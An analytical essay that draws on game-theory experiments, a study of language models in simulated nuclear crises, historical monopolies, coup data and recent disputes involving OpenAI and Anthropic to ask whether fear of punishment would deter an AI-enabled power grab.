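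*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) attributes the breakdown of cooperation to fear of counter-punishment. People who cooperated were less willing to punish those who did not, and groups earned less than they did without any punishment. The students in the experiment were all equally powerful. A government thinking of cutting off a much stronger country, or an employee thinking of exposing a chief executive, would presumably have more to fear.

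Governments have some advantages over the students, who could not make joint threats. The students' identifying numbers also changed every round, so none of them could gain a reputation for standing up to free riders. An alliance that announced its response in advance and shared the losses from any retaliation might be much less timid.

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups in which some members could punish more strongly than others. Every punishment point cost one unit to use, but in four versions of the game one member of each group could do more damage with it than the other three. In two further versions, everyone had equal power. The researchers thought a strong player might keep order alone, which would solve the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to act. But a strong player also has less to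 fear from the others, so it might free ride and leave the whole group worse off.

Groups whose members had unequal punishing power cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average power. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more. So cooperation can survive large differences in power, at least when the strongest player is willing to help enforce it. This is only mildly reassuring about a leader who wants to break the rules, because the group would lose its best enforcer and have to rely on its weaker members.

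The total amount of punishing power also matters. Nikiforakis and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which cooperation fell steadily as punishment became less effective, and broke down when punishment was too weak. Suppose one player can take away 6 units for each unit spent and the other three can take away 2 each. The average is 3, the same as in a group where everyone can take away 3. But if the strong player breaks the rules and the three weak players spend one unit each, they can take away only 6 units in total, compared with 9 in the equal group.

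No one in these groups could win permanent control. A closer test of the final-period argument would let one player gamble, at known odds, on taking all later earnings, while the other three kept the power to punish a failed attempt. Experimenters could see whether the three would pay to punish, and whether the threat of punishment deterred the gamble.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also begun to put AI systems in contests that one side can win outright. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Of the 21 games, 86 per cent ended in an outright win, and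 the final balance between the two sides decided the rest.

Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline, so the players knew which round would be the last. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with deadlines. It was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline.

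Knowing when the game would end therefore seems to have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, as the theory of last rounds suggests. But its win rates come from only four open-ended games and eight with deadlines, and the scenarios differed in other ways. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 was about to lose and had little reason to hold back. The head of an AI company that was falling behind might take the same kind of risk without believing that victory would put anyone beyond punishment.

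Payne also found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and that no model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Partners that behaved this way would certainly be willing to punish a leader, perhaps disastrously. However, a language model loses nothing in a simulated nuclear war, and Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts facing the same crisis. The games are better evidence of what might happen if leaders handed such decisions to AI than of how leaders would decide themselves.

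### Would a leader behave like the students?

The students had very little to lose. In two of the three Los Angeles sessions, losing a fight cost 75 cents, and the experimenters gave each student $6 in points at the start so that nobody would go bankrupt. Tingley's wars cost each side 20 cents. A leader who fails to seize power could lose a fortune or go to prison, but the prize would be larger too. Multiplying every payoff by a million doesn't change the break-even odds for someone who cares only about average winnings. But most people become more cautious when they could lose everything, so the students probably gambled more readily than they would have with their lives at stake.

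Neutral wording may also have made fighting easier. Students who chose "flip" broke no law and betrayed no one, while a company head seizing power would have to break promises to colleagues, some of whom might refuse to help. On the other hand, the experimenters did not select students for ambition, and people who reach the top of a government or a large company may want power more than the average student does and be more confident of winning it. Tingley expects people with more experience of shifting power to reach the predicted behaviour sooner, and sees no clear reason why they would care less about how long the future is.

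Another difference is that Tingley's students could practice. They responded more strongly to a longer future once they had played the game many times, but a leader may get only one chance to seize power. Explanation might partly substitute for experience. In a separate test with a game theory class, Tingley found that students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games made higher first-round offers. They also seemed somewhat more likely to reject offers, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A leader with good advisers might therefore work out the value of a permanent victory without having fought for one before.

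## What history shows about overwhelming leads and punished power grabs

Nobody has yet used AI to become impossible to punish, so the historical evidence bears on only parts of the final-period argument. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and in 1521 Spain destroyed the Aztec Empire, which never recovered enough to retaliate. These cases show what countries have done with an overwhelming lead, while coups show the odds facing a person who seizes power when many others can still retaliate. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because most coup leaders have no great technological lead and President Truman already held office lawfully.

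### Four years with the only bombs

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Between those tests, most of America's possible rivals were badly weakened. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes continental Europe in ruins, Britain close to financial crisis and the Soviet Union facing a huge task of reconstruction.

The American arsenal was small, though. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy (1993). The higher estimates come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

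| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, NRDC estimate | Official total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Even these numbers flatter the arsenal. In early 1947 it probably amounted to parts for about seven bombs, none of them completely assembled.

Very few people knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put civilians in charge of nuclear weapons, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. If even McMahon did not know the size of the lead, a foreign government deciding whether to resist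 would have had to guess.

American officials, too, were guessing how long the lead would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin collects their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
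| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest | Probably mid-1953 |

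Only Vandenberg predicted a Soviet bomb too early, and within six months he had changed his estimate to five years. Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, yet his estimate was further off than almost everyone's. One reason was that his organisation secretly controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, which most people wrongly thought was rare. He also judged that the ruined Soviet economy could not support a nuclear industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but did not account for Stalin's ability to starve civilians of resources and strip factories from Eastern Europe. Groves also seems to have left out the large amount of information Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project.

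Groves had the best view of the leading project, and he badly overestimated its lead. Gordin sees a similar difficulty in forecasting AI today, when companies rather than armies keep the secrets. A company head who makes the same mistake might break a promise, believing nobody could catch up for a decade, and then see a rival catch up in four years.

The mistake may have helped in the 1940s by reducing the pressure on the United States to attack. Under the models of shifting power described earlier, a country has most reason to attack when it expects to lose its advantage soon. An American government that had known in September 1948 that a Soviet test was eleven months away would have felt more pressure to strike than one that expected the test in 1953.

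### Why the United States held back

Some people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how states should manage the race for AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. (Much of what Russell said was about threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons.) The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread inside the US government and influenced postwar planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it. But in August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech openly calling for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech.

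Soviet leaders took the danger of an American attack seriously. In November 1947, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, nearly two years before his country had one. When the Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, the government said nothing. Gordin argues that Soviet leaders hinted at an arsenal because it might deter an attack, and kept quiet about the test because the discovery of a new arsenal might provoke one.

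The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and the simplest of several explanations historians have offered is that it had too few bombs. This explanation doesn't depend on fear of later punishment, because a leader who cannot win cannot expect to reach a final period, when there is no later punishment to fear. It fits 1947 well, but it fits 1949 less well, when the official count was thirteen times as high. It hardly fits 1952, when the count was 841, although by then the Soviet Union had some bombs of its own.

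War would also have brought heavy losses. *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes American planners who expected Soviet tanks to pour across Western Europe and hoped that atomic bombing would halt them at some point. One plan, called Pincher, envisaged a blockade, a gradual build-up of American forces and an air offensive. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have been occupying Paris. Fear of punishment matters a great deal here because the Soviet Union could not answer an atomic bomb with one of its own, but it could use its army to retaliate against people the United States wanted to protect.

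Allies were another restraint. Pincher relied on Britain as the main base for counterattacks, and on forward air bases that were not yet available. A British government that thought the Americans had started an unnecessary war could have refused to let them use its airfields. Such a refusal is also a kind of punishment, since the leader loses help it still needs. The restraint would have weakened once American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from home, and it would be weaker still for an AI developer whose main assets were in its own country.

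There were also moral objections to preventive war. Gentile writes that it offended a powerful American ideal of never striking first. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, argues that key officials deliberately built a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, despite the long-standing habit of using every new weapon. If Truman held back because he thought a first strike was wrong, he would presumably have done so even with no one left to punish him. But officials who favoured preventive war and kept their language vague may have feared voters, Congress or an embarrassing headline, so the restraint is consistent with both conscience and fear.

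Domestic politics didn't always favour restraint, either. Craig and Radchenko argue that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperating with the Soviet Union over the bomb, but found that pursuing this would be political suicide, especially after the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. American voters could have punished Truman for trusting Stalin as well as for attacking the Soviet Union.

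These explanations are hard to separate because they all point the same way for most of those years. The costs alone might have been enough. It seems fairly clear that the United States never reached a final period, since Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 even though only the United States had the bomb. The case therefore doesn't show how Truman would have behaved if the Soviet Union had been helpless. It does suggest that a monopoly on the most powerful technology isn't necessarily a monopoly on power. An AI leader would also face rivals with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked for those four years.

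### The conquest of the Aztecs

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more alarming comparison, writing that the only nation with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". They use the conquest to illustrate a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals entirely at that nation's mercy. They distinguish this from an advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence.

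The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is an example of a final period, after which the losing side can no longer punish the winner. After Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell in August 1521, the Aztec state never again had an army that could punish Spain, and Spanish rule lasted three centuries. Anyone who had relied on a Spanish promise had to hope for Spanish goodwill or appeal to Spanish courts.

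The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire is a much weaker example of what superior technology can do unaided. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox then struck the capital and killed a great many people, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he brought tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), therefore reject the old story of a few hundred adventurers toppling an empire and attribute much of the victory to these allies and to disease.

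The allies could have finished Cortés off in 1520, but they helped him because the enemy they knew seemed worse. A modern leader too weak to dominate everyone might still win the same way, by recruiting the enemies of his or her opponents. The recruits might not learn what the leader intended for them until it was too late to resist.

Cortés was never beyond punishment. He had sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, who sent an expedition in 1520 to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and persuaded most of its soldiers to join him. The Spanish crown later made him a marquess, but it also took the government of Mexico away from him. Even after his complete victory over the Aztecs, he still answered to a king, much as an AI company with no competitors left would still answer to a government.

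### How often coups succeed

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count 457 attempted coups in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive, and treat it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

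With the simple payoffs used earlier, a very patient leader gains by defecting once the chance of success exceeds one half. Coups have succeeded about half the time, so many plotters were not foolish to try even by that standard, and those who valued power more highly had better reason to.

A week is a low bar. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as failures, but a junta that lasted eight days would count as a success. The list also includes some coup leaders who didn't want to keep power. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for example, held elections and banned members of the military from standing.

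The more serious limitation for AI is that Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which a sitting leader had seized extra powers, often called self-coups. A president who used obedient AI to ignore the courts would be attempting a self-coup. A power grab by the head of a private company would not count either, since the plotters must belong to the state. The figure of 49.7 per cent is best read as the success rate of insiders who lack supreme power and try to take it by surprise, usually with the help of soldiers. Someone who already runs the government, or the AI systems it depends on, might have better odds.

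### What happens to the winners

A leader who holds power through the first week after seizing it can still be punished later. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of national leaders from 1875 to 2004. The dataset records how each leader gained and lost office and what happened to them within a year of leaving.

| How the leader lost office | Number of leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
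|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| By irregular means at home, mostly force | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

The 567 include both former plotters and lawful presidents whom plotters overthrew, so not all of them were punished usurpers. But people who take power irregularly often lose it the same way. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 158 of the 308 leaders (51 per cent) in the Archigos data for 1945 to 2015 who took power irregularly also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who came in by the rules.

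Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate of how often usurpers are punished. If ousted usurpers fare about as well as other ousted leaders, about 41 per cent of successful usurpers (51 per cent times 81 per cent) will later go into exile, go to prison or die after irregular removal, and about 20 per cent will go to prison or die. These figures are crude because the periods differ and usurpers may well have more enemies than elected presidents do. They also leave out the delay before punishment. A ruler who holds power for fifteen years before being executed may still think seizing it was worthwhile.

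It matters whether exile counts as a punishment. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) covers 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Fifty-eight per cent eventually went home, after an average of more than six and a half years. Thailand's Chatichai Choonhavan was back within five months of the 1991 coup against him, while Pascal Lissouba of the Republic of the Congo spent over 22 years hoping to return and died in France. Kubota and colleagues conclude that exile does not generally work as a punishment, and many rulers choose it to avoid something worse. So 20 per cent is a better guide than 41 per cent to how often a successful usurper is made to suffer.

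The figures are a little higher for dictators. In *Accountable for what?* (2013), the political scientist Escribà-Folch reports that 47 per cent of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 were imprisoned, went into exile or died as a result. In other work, Escribà-Folch finds that rulers who had concentrated power in themselves were more likely to suffer than those who had governed through an army or a party. New democracies often failed to bring former dictators to justice, for strategic reasons. Punishment was more likely in regions with more dictatorships.

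In many of these cases, the punisher was probably another strongman removing a rival, which weakens the hope that surviving institutions will hold a leader to account. Such a rival may frighten a usurper as much as a court would, but he has no interest in restoring the broken bargain, and the public may only exchange one unaccountable ruler for another.

Democratic successors have a reason to be lenient. Goemans and colleagues found that, among 56 transitions to democracy since 1974, new democracies failed more often where the old ruler had suffered some punishment. The difference was marginal and may be due to the kind of country where people want revenge rather than to the punishment itself. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue that outgoing autocrats can often obtain credible protection before they agree to leave. Such deals probably end some dictatorships sooner,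 but they also give would-be dictators reason to expect that they could negotiate their way out of the worst punishment.

A more certain threat of punishment might deter a power grab, but it also gives a leader who has already seized power a reason to hold on to the end. Krcmaric reports in *Where do ousted dictators go* that since the late 1990s, rulers who presided over mass atrocities have become much less likely to go into exile, while other rulers go at the same rate as before. With no safe place to retire to, those responsible for atrocities tend to fight longer civil wars. If someone seized control with the help of AI and then wavered, promises to prosecute might make it harder to persuade them to give it up.

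### Punishers and protectors abroad

Foreign governments can refuse to recognise a new regime, cut off its aid or impose economic sanctions. Marinov and Goemans (2014) found in *Coups and Democracy* that most successful coups before 1991 led to lasting rule by the winners, while most of those afterwards led to competitive elections. After the Cold War, the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold such elections. Marinov and Goemans attribute the change to international pressure, which they think also helps explain why coups became rarer. If they are right, outsiders punished some coup leaders and discouraged other people from attempting coups.

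Scholars have long disputed how much sanctions contribute. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes, about 35 per cent. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40, which would put the success rate at about 4 per cent. Of the rest, he attributed 18 to the use of force, found no sign of a concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and thought three impossible to judge.

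Much of the disagreement is about whether to credit sanctions when a government also faced military force. Hufbauer and his co-authors counted a success if sanctions had made a real contribution, while Pape counted only cases that force could not explain. Pape's standard is more relevant to a leader considering a power grab if foreign armies are unlikely to intervene, as when the state has nuclear weapons. Neither rate measures the chance that a usurper suffers, because sanctions can cost the people behind a policy a lot of money without changing the policy.

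Niger is a recent test of whether other countries will keep punishing a leader who seizes power. After General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew the elected president in July 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to invade. It lifted most of the sanctions about seven months later, while the ousted president was still in custody. In 2025 Tchiani had himself made transitional president until at least 2030, and his regime dissolved the political parties.

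The most serious threat to Tchiani, the leader of Niger's junta, came from his own side. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in Niger's capital for several hours. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, says the alleged plotters included junior officers and frontline troops who had suffered from a worsening insurgency. They had the means to punish Tchiani because he depended on them to fight. Automated forces might one day end that dependence.

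This time foreigners intervened on the ruler's behalf. Russian paramilitaries helped put down the revolt, and an expert interviewed for allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) thought the junta had come out of it weaker and more dependent on Russia. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso, Niger's partners in the Alliance of Sahel States, also sided with the junta, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026).

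This complicates the reply to the final-period argument. When several powers survive, a usurper who loses one patron may find another. The Western pressure that Marinov and Goemans describe worked in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when poor countries had few alternatives to Western aid. Punishment by outsiders may therefore be most effective when they are united or one of them is dominant, and a more even balance of power could make punishment easier to escape. A person who captured a country with AI would presumably have something valuable to offer a protector. But Russia can now make demands that Tchiani would find hard to refuse, so he still answers to outsiders, though different ones.

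### The coups nobody attempted

Punishment doesn't always deter, even when it is severe and everyone has seen it. Goemans and colleagues describe how eight Haitian presidents lost office between December 1908 and July 1915, yet someone was always willing to succeed them. Four of the eight went into exile, one went to prison, one died in an explosion, one was executed, and a mob tore one to pieces.

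Goemans and colleagues suggest that life out of power may have been just as dangerous, since rulers persecuted their rivals, while the presidency at least offered a chance to get rich. In the earlier model, this lowers the value of keeping the bargain. If that value falls from 3 a round to 1.5, while winning is still worth 5 and failing 1, a very patient leader needs only a 12.5 per cent chance of success instead of 50. The head of an AI company who believes that a rival will seize power if nobody else does is in a similar position. Threatening them with a harsher sentence may achieve less than convincing them that they will be safe if they hold back.

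Recent coups in Africa also make deterrence look weak. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists six countries where soldiers have taken power since 2020, including Burkina Faso, where it happened twice. Soldiers also took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025. A year later, the junta was still in charge and had postponed the promised elections indefinitely, according to Ndong's *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (2026).

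Lists of coup attempts leave out the people whom the threat of punishment stopped. Suppose that in some period 100 groups of officers consider a coup. Eighty have a 10 per cent chance of success and twenty have a 50 per cent chance. If nobody feared punishment, all 100 would try and about 18 would succeed. If fear of punishment stops the eighty with poor odds, there will be 20 attempts and about 10 successes. A historian who looked only at those attempts would see that half succeeded and might conclude that plotters had little to fear, even though fear of punishment had prevented 80 of the 100 possible attempts.

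*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters who risk prison, exile or death will not move without some assurance of success, so the success rate of about one half covers only coup attempts whose plotters had that assurance. The study counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent, there must have been many officers who never wanted power and some who wanted it but were afraid. The totals don't show how many there were of each.

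Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Powell and Thyne found that coups had become less common since the 1960s, while 12 of the 18 attempts after the start of 2003 succeeded. Stronger deterrence would lead to fewer attempts with a higher success rate. But the high success rate could also be luck, since if each attempt had an even chance, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about one time in eight. And coups may have become rarer for reasons largely unrelated to punishment, such as rising incomes.

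Sanctions data have the same gap. Studies of imposed sanctions can miss the threats that worked best, because a government that backs down when another country threatens sanctions may never appear in them.

Counting plots as well as attempts would help a little. The Cline Center, a research group at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies in its coup data. Powell and Thyne leave them out because newspapers miss many plots and governments invent others as an excuse to arrest opponents. Neither approach can count officers who considered a coup, decided the odds were too poor and told nobody.

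## How AI companies have been punished so far, and whether automation would weaken the punishers

The head of an AI company who seized power would face many of the people who have already tried to punish AI companies for lesser things. Directors, state attorneys general, critics and the US government have each made at least one serious attempt, with mixed results. Much of their leverage comes from companies and governments still needing many people to cooperate, and advanced AI could reduce that need.

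### Staff and investors

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors could legally do this without anyone's consent. But according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left the same day, and three more people then left.

Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Mira Murati, the board's first interim chief executive, campaigned to bring Altman back, and Emmett Shear, its second, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors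 who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The attempt therefore hurt the directors more than it hurt Altman, and there is little sign that the dismissal weakened him. He rejoined the board the following March, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

The employees could presumably have used the same threat against a chief executive they no longer supported. They had leverage because OpenAI could not function without them and another company was ready to hire them. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. A leader who makes the staff rich can probably count on support from some of them in a dispute with the board.

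Automation would weaken this leverage. Suppose a company's output depends only on how much work gets done, and nine-tenths of its staff walk out. Output falls by 90 per cent if people do all the work, but by only 4.5 per cent if AI systems do 95 per cent of it and keep running under the chief executive. The fall would be larger if the AI systems depended on the remaining human work, such as repairing data centres. Even so, employees who wanted to restrain their chief executive would do better to act while the company still needed most of them.

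### Courts and attorneys general

OpenAI changed its restructuring plan under pressure from state officials. In December 2024 it proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and ending its non-profit parent's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to protect the non-profit's charitable assets. In May 2025, after talks with both of them, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control.

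The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the non-profit can stop the release of a model. OpenAI said it changed its plan because of its talks with the attorneys general and what it had heard from civic leaders. It was also under pressure from former employees and from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, so the officials may not deserve all the credit. But this is the clearest case of a threatened punishment changing what an AI company did.

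State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026 over alleged harm to users. In November, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new lawsuits accusing AI companies of losing control of their systems. It is too early to say whether these cases will change how the companies behave.

Legal punishment is slow. OpenAI and the attorneys general took ten months to go from the first proposal to a settlement. A company head who expected to be beyond punishment within six months might treat a lawsuit as a nuisance, although judges can issue emergency orders much faster. People also have to carry out a judge's order. If a judge ordered a company to shut down a system, the company's engineers would normally do it, or police could enter the building. A leader whose AI systems ran and guarded the data centres would need much less human cooperation to defy the order.

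### A dropped pledge and a damaged reputation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

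In a longer explanation announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought that would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

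The most prominent attempt to punish Anthropic for this came almost nine months later, on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement gave the February change as an example. The signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several people who want AI developed as fast as possible.

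More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. By then, Anthropic had raised over $81 billion in the largest public share sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. These figures come from Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the statement's organiser and have no obvious reason to play down its effect. The shares might have sold for more without the statement, and any damage to recruitment or to relations with lawmakers would take longer to appear. But the company had not reinstated its old promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing for the share sale as showing that the company still treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

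Anthropic announced this change on its own website, so it was easy to detect, but critics could not impose a significant penalty for it. People who sign a statement can hurt a company only if customers, employees, investors or governments act on it. A company whose AI did most of its work, and whose customers had no alternative supplier, would have less reason to care what customers, employees and investors thought.

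Competition also helped to undo the pledge. The reply to the final-period argument relies on rivals to punish a leader who breaks a promise, but here the rivals gave the company a reason to break one. Shared power probably protects promises not to dominate others better than promises to go slowly, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead for nothing, whereas a company that respects an election result gives up very little to its competitors.

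### Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders

Anthropic's share structure gives public shareholders little chance to punish its leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before any shares were sold to the public, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. The founders would win those votes even if every public shareholder opposed them.

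Dual-class share structures like this are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's version has some unusual limits. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot use it without support from other founders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

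A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company and that the trust is meant to help it balance profit against its public purpose. The directors they choose could dismiss a chief executive, though OpenAI's directors had that power too. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If AI replaced most employees, fewer people would hold the employee votes, and the founders might win them over more easily.

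Giving shareholders more power might not help. They mostly punish low profits, so a company protected from them can keep promises that reduce its profits. But that protection requires a lot of trust in the founders, the people most able to misuse the company's AI.

Investors can still refuse to provide new money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the share sale at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even if the company had received all $81 billion from the sale, it would have had only about a quarter of what it had promised to spend, so it still needs years of revenue or more investment. An AI company that could fund its growth from profits would escape this pressure as well.

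### The government against Anthropic

The US government has used much harsher measures. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

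The dates below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tells the department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
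| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept similar terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February and 3 March | President Trump and Hegseth label Anthropic a supply chain risk, order all federal agencies to stop using its products and ban defence contractors from doing any business with it |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days |
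| August | A federal judge in California rules against the government |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington, D.C., rules 2–1 for the government in a separate case |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The two courts were considering different legal powers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the California judge called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" and found "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a law on the security of government supplies. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering all its options, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects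 the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The sanctions did not achieve their original aim, because Anthropic refused the terms it was given and went to court. They also did not cripple the company, which completed its record share sale less than two months after losing the appeal. Other AI companies may have concluded that resisting the government would hurt them, but that effect would be hard to measure.

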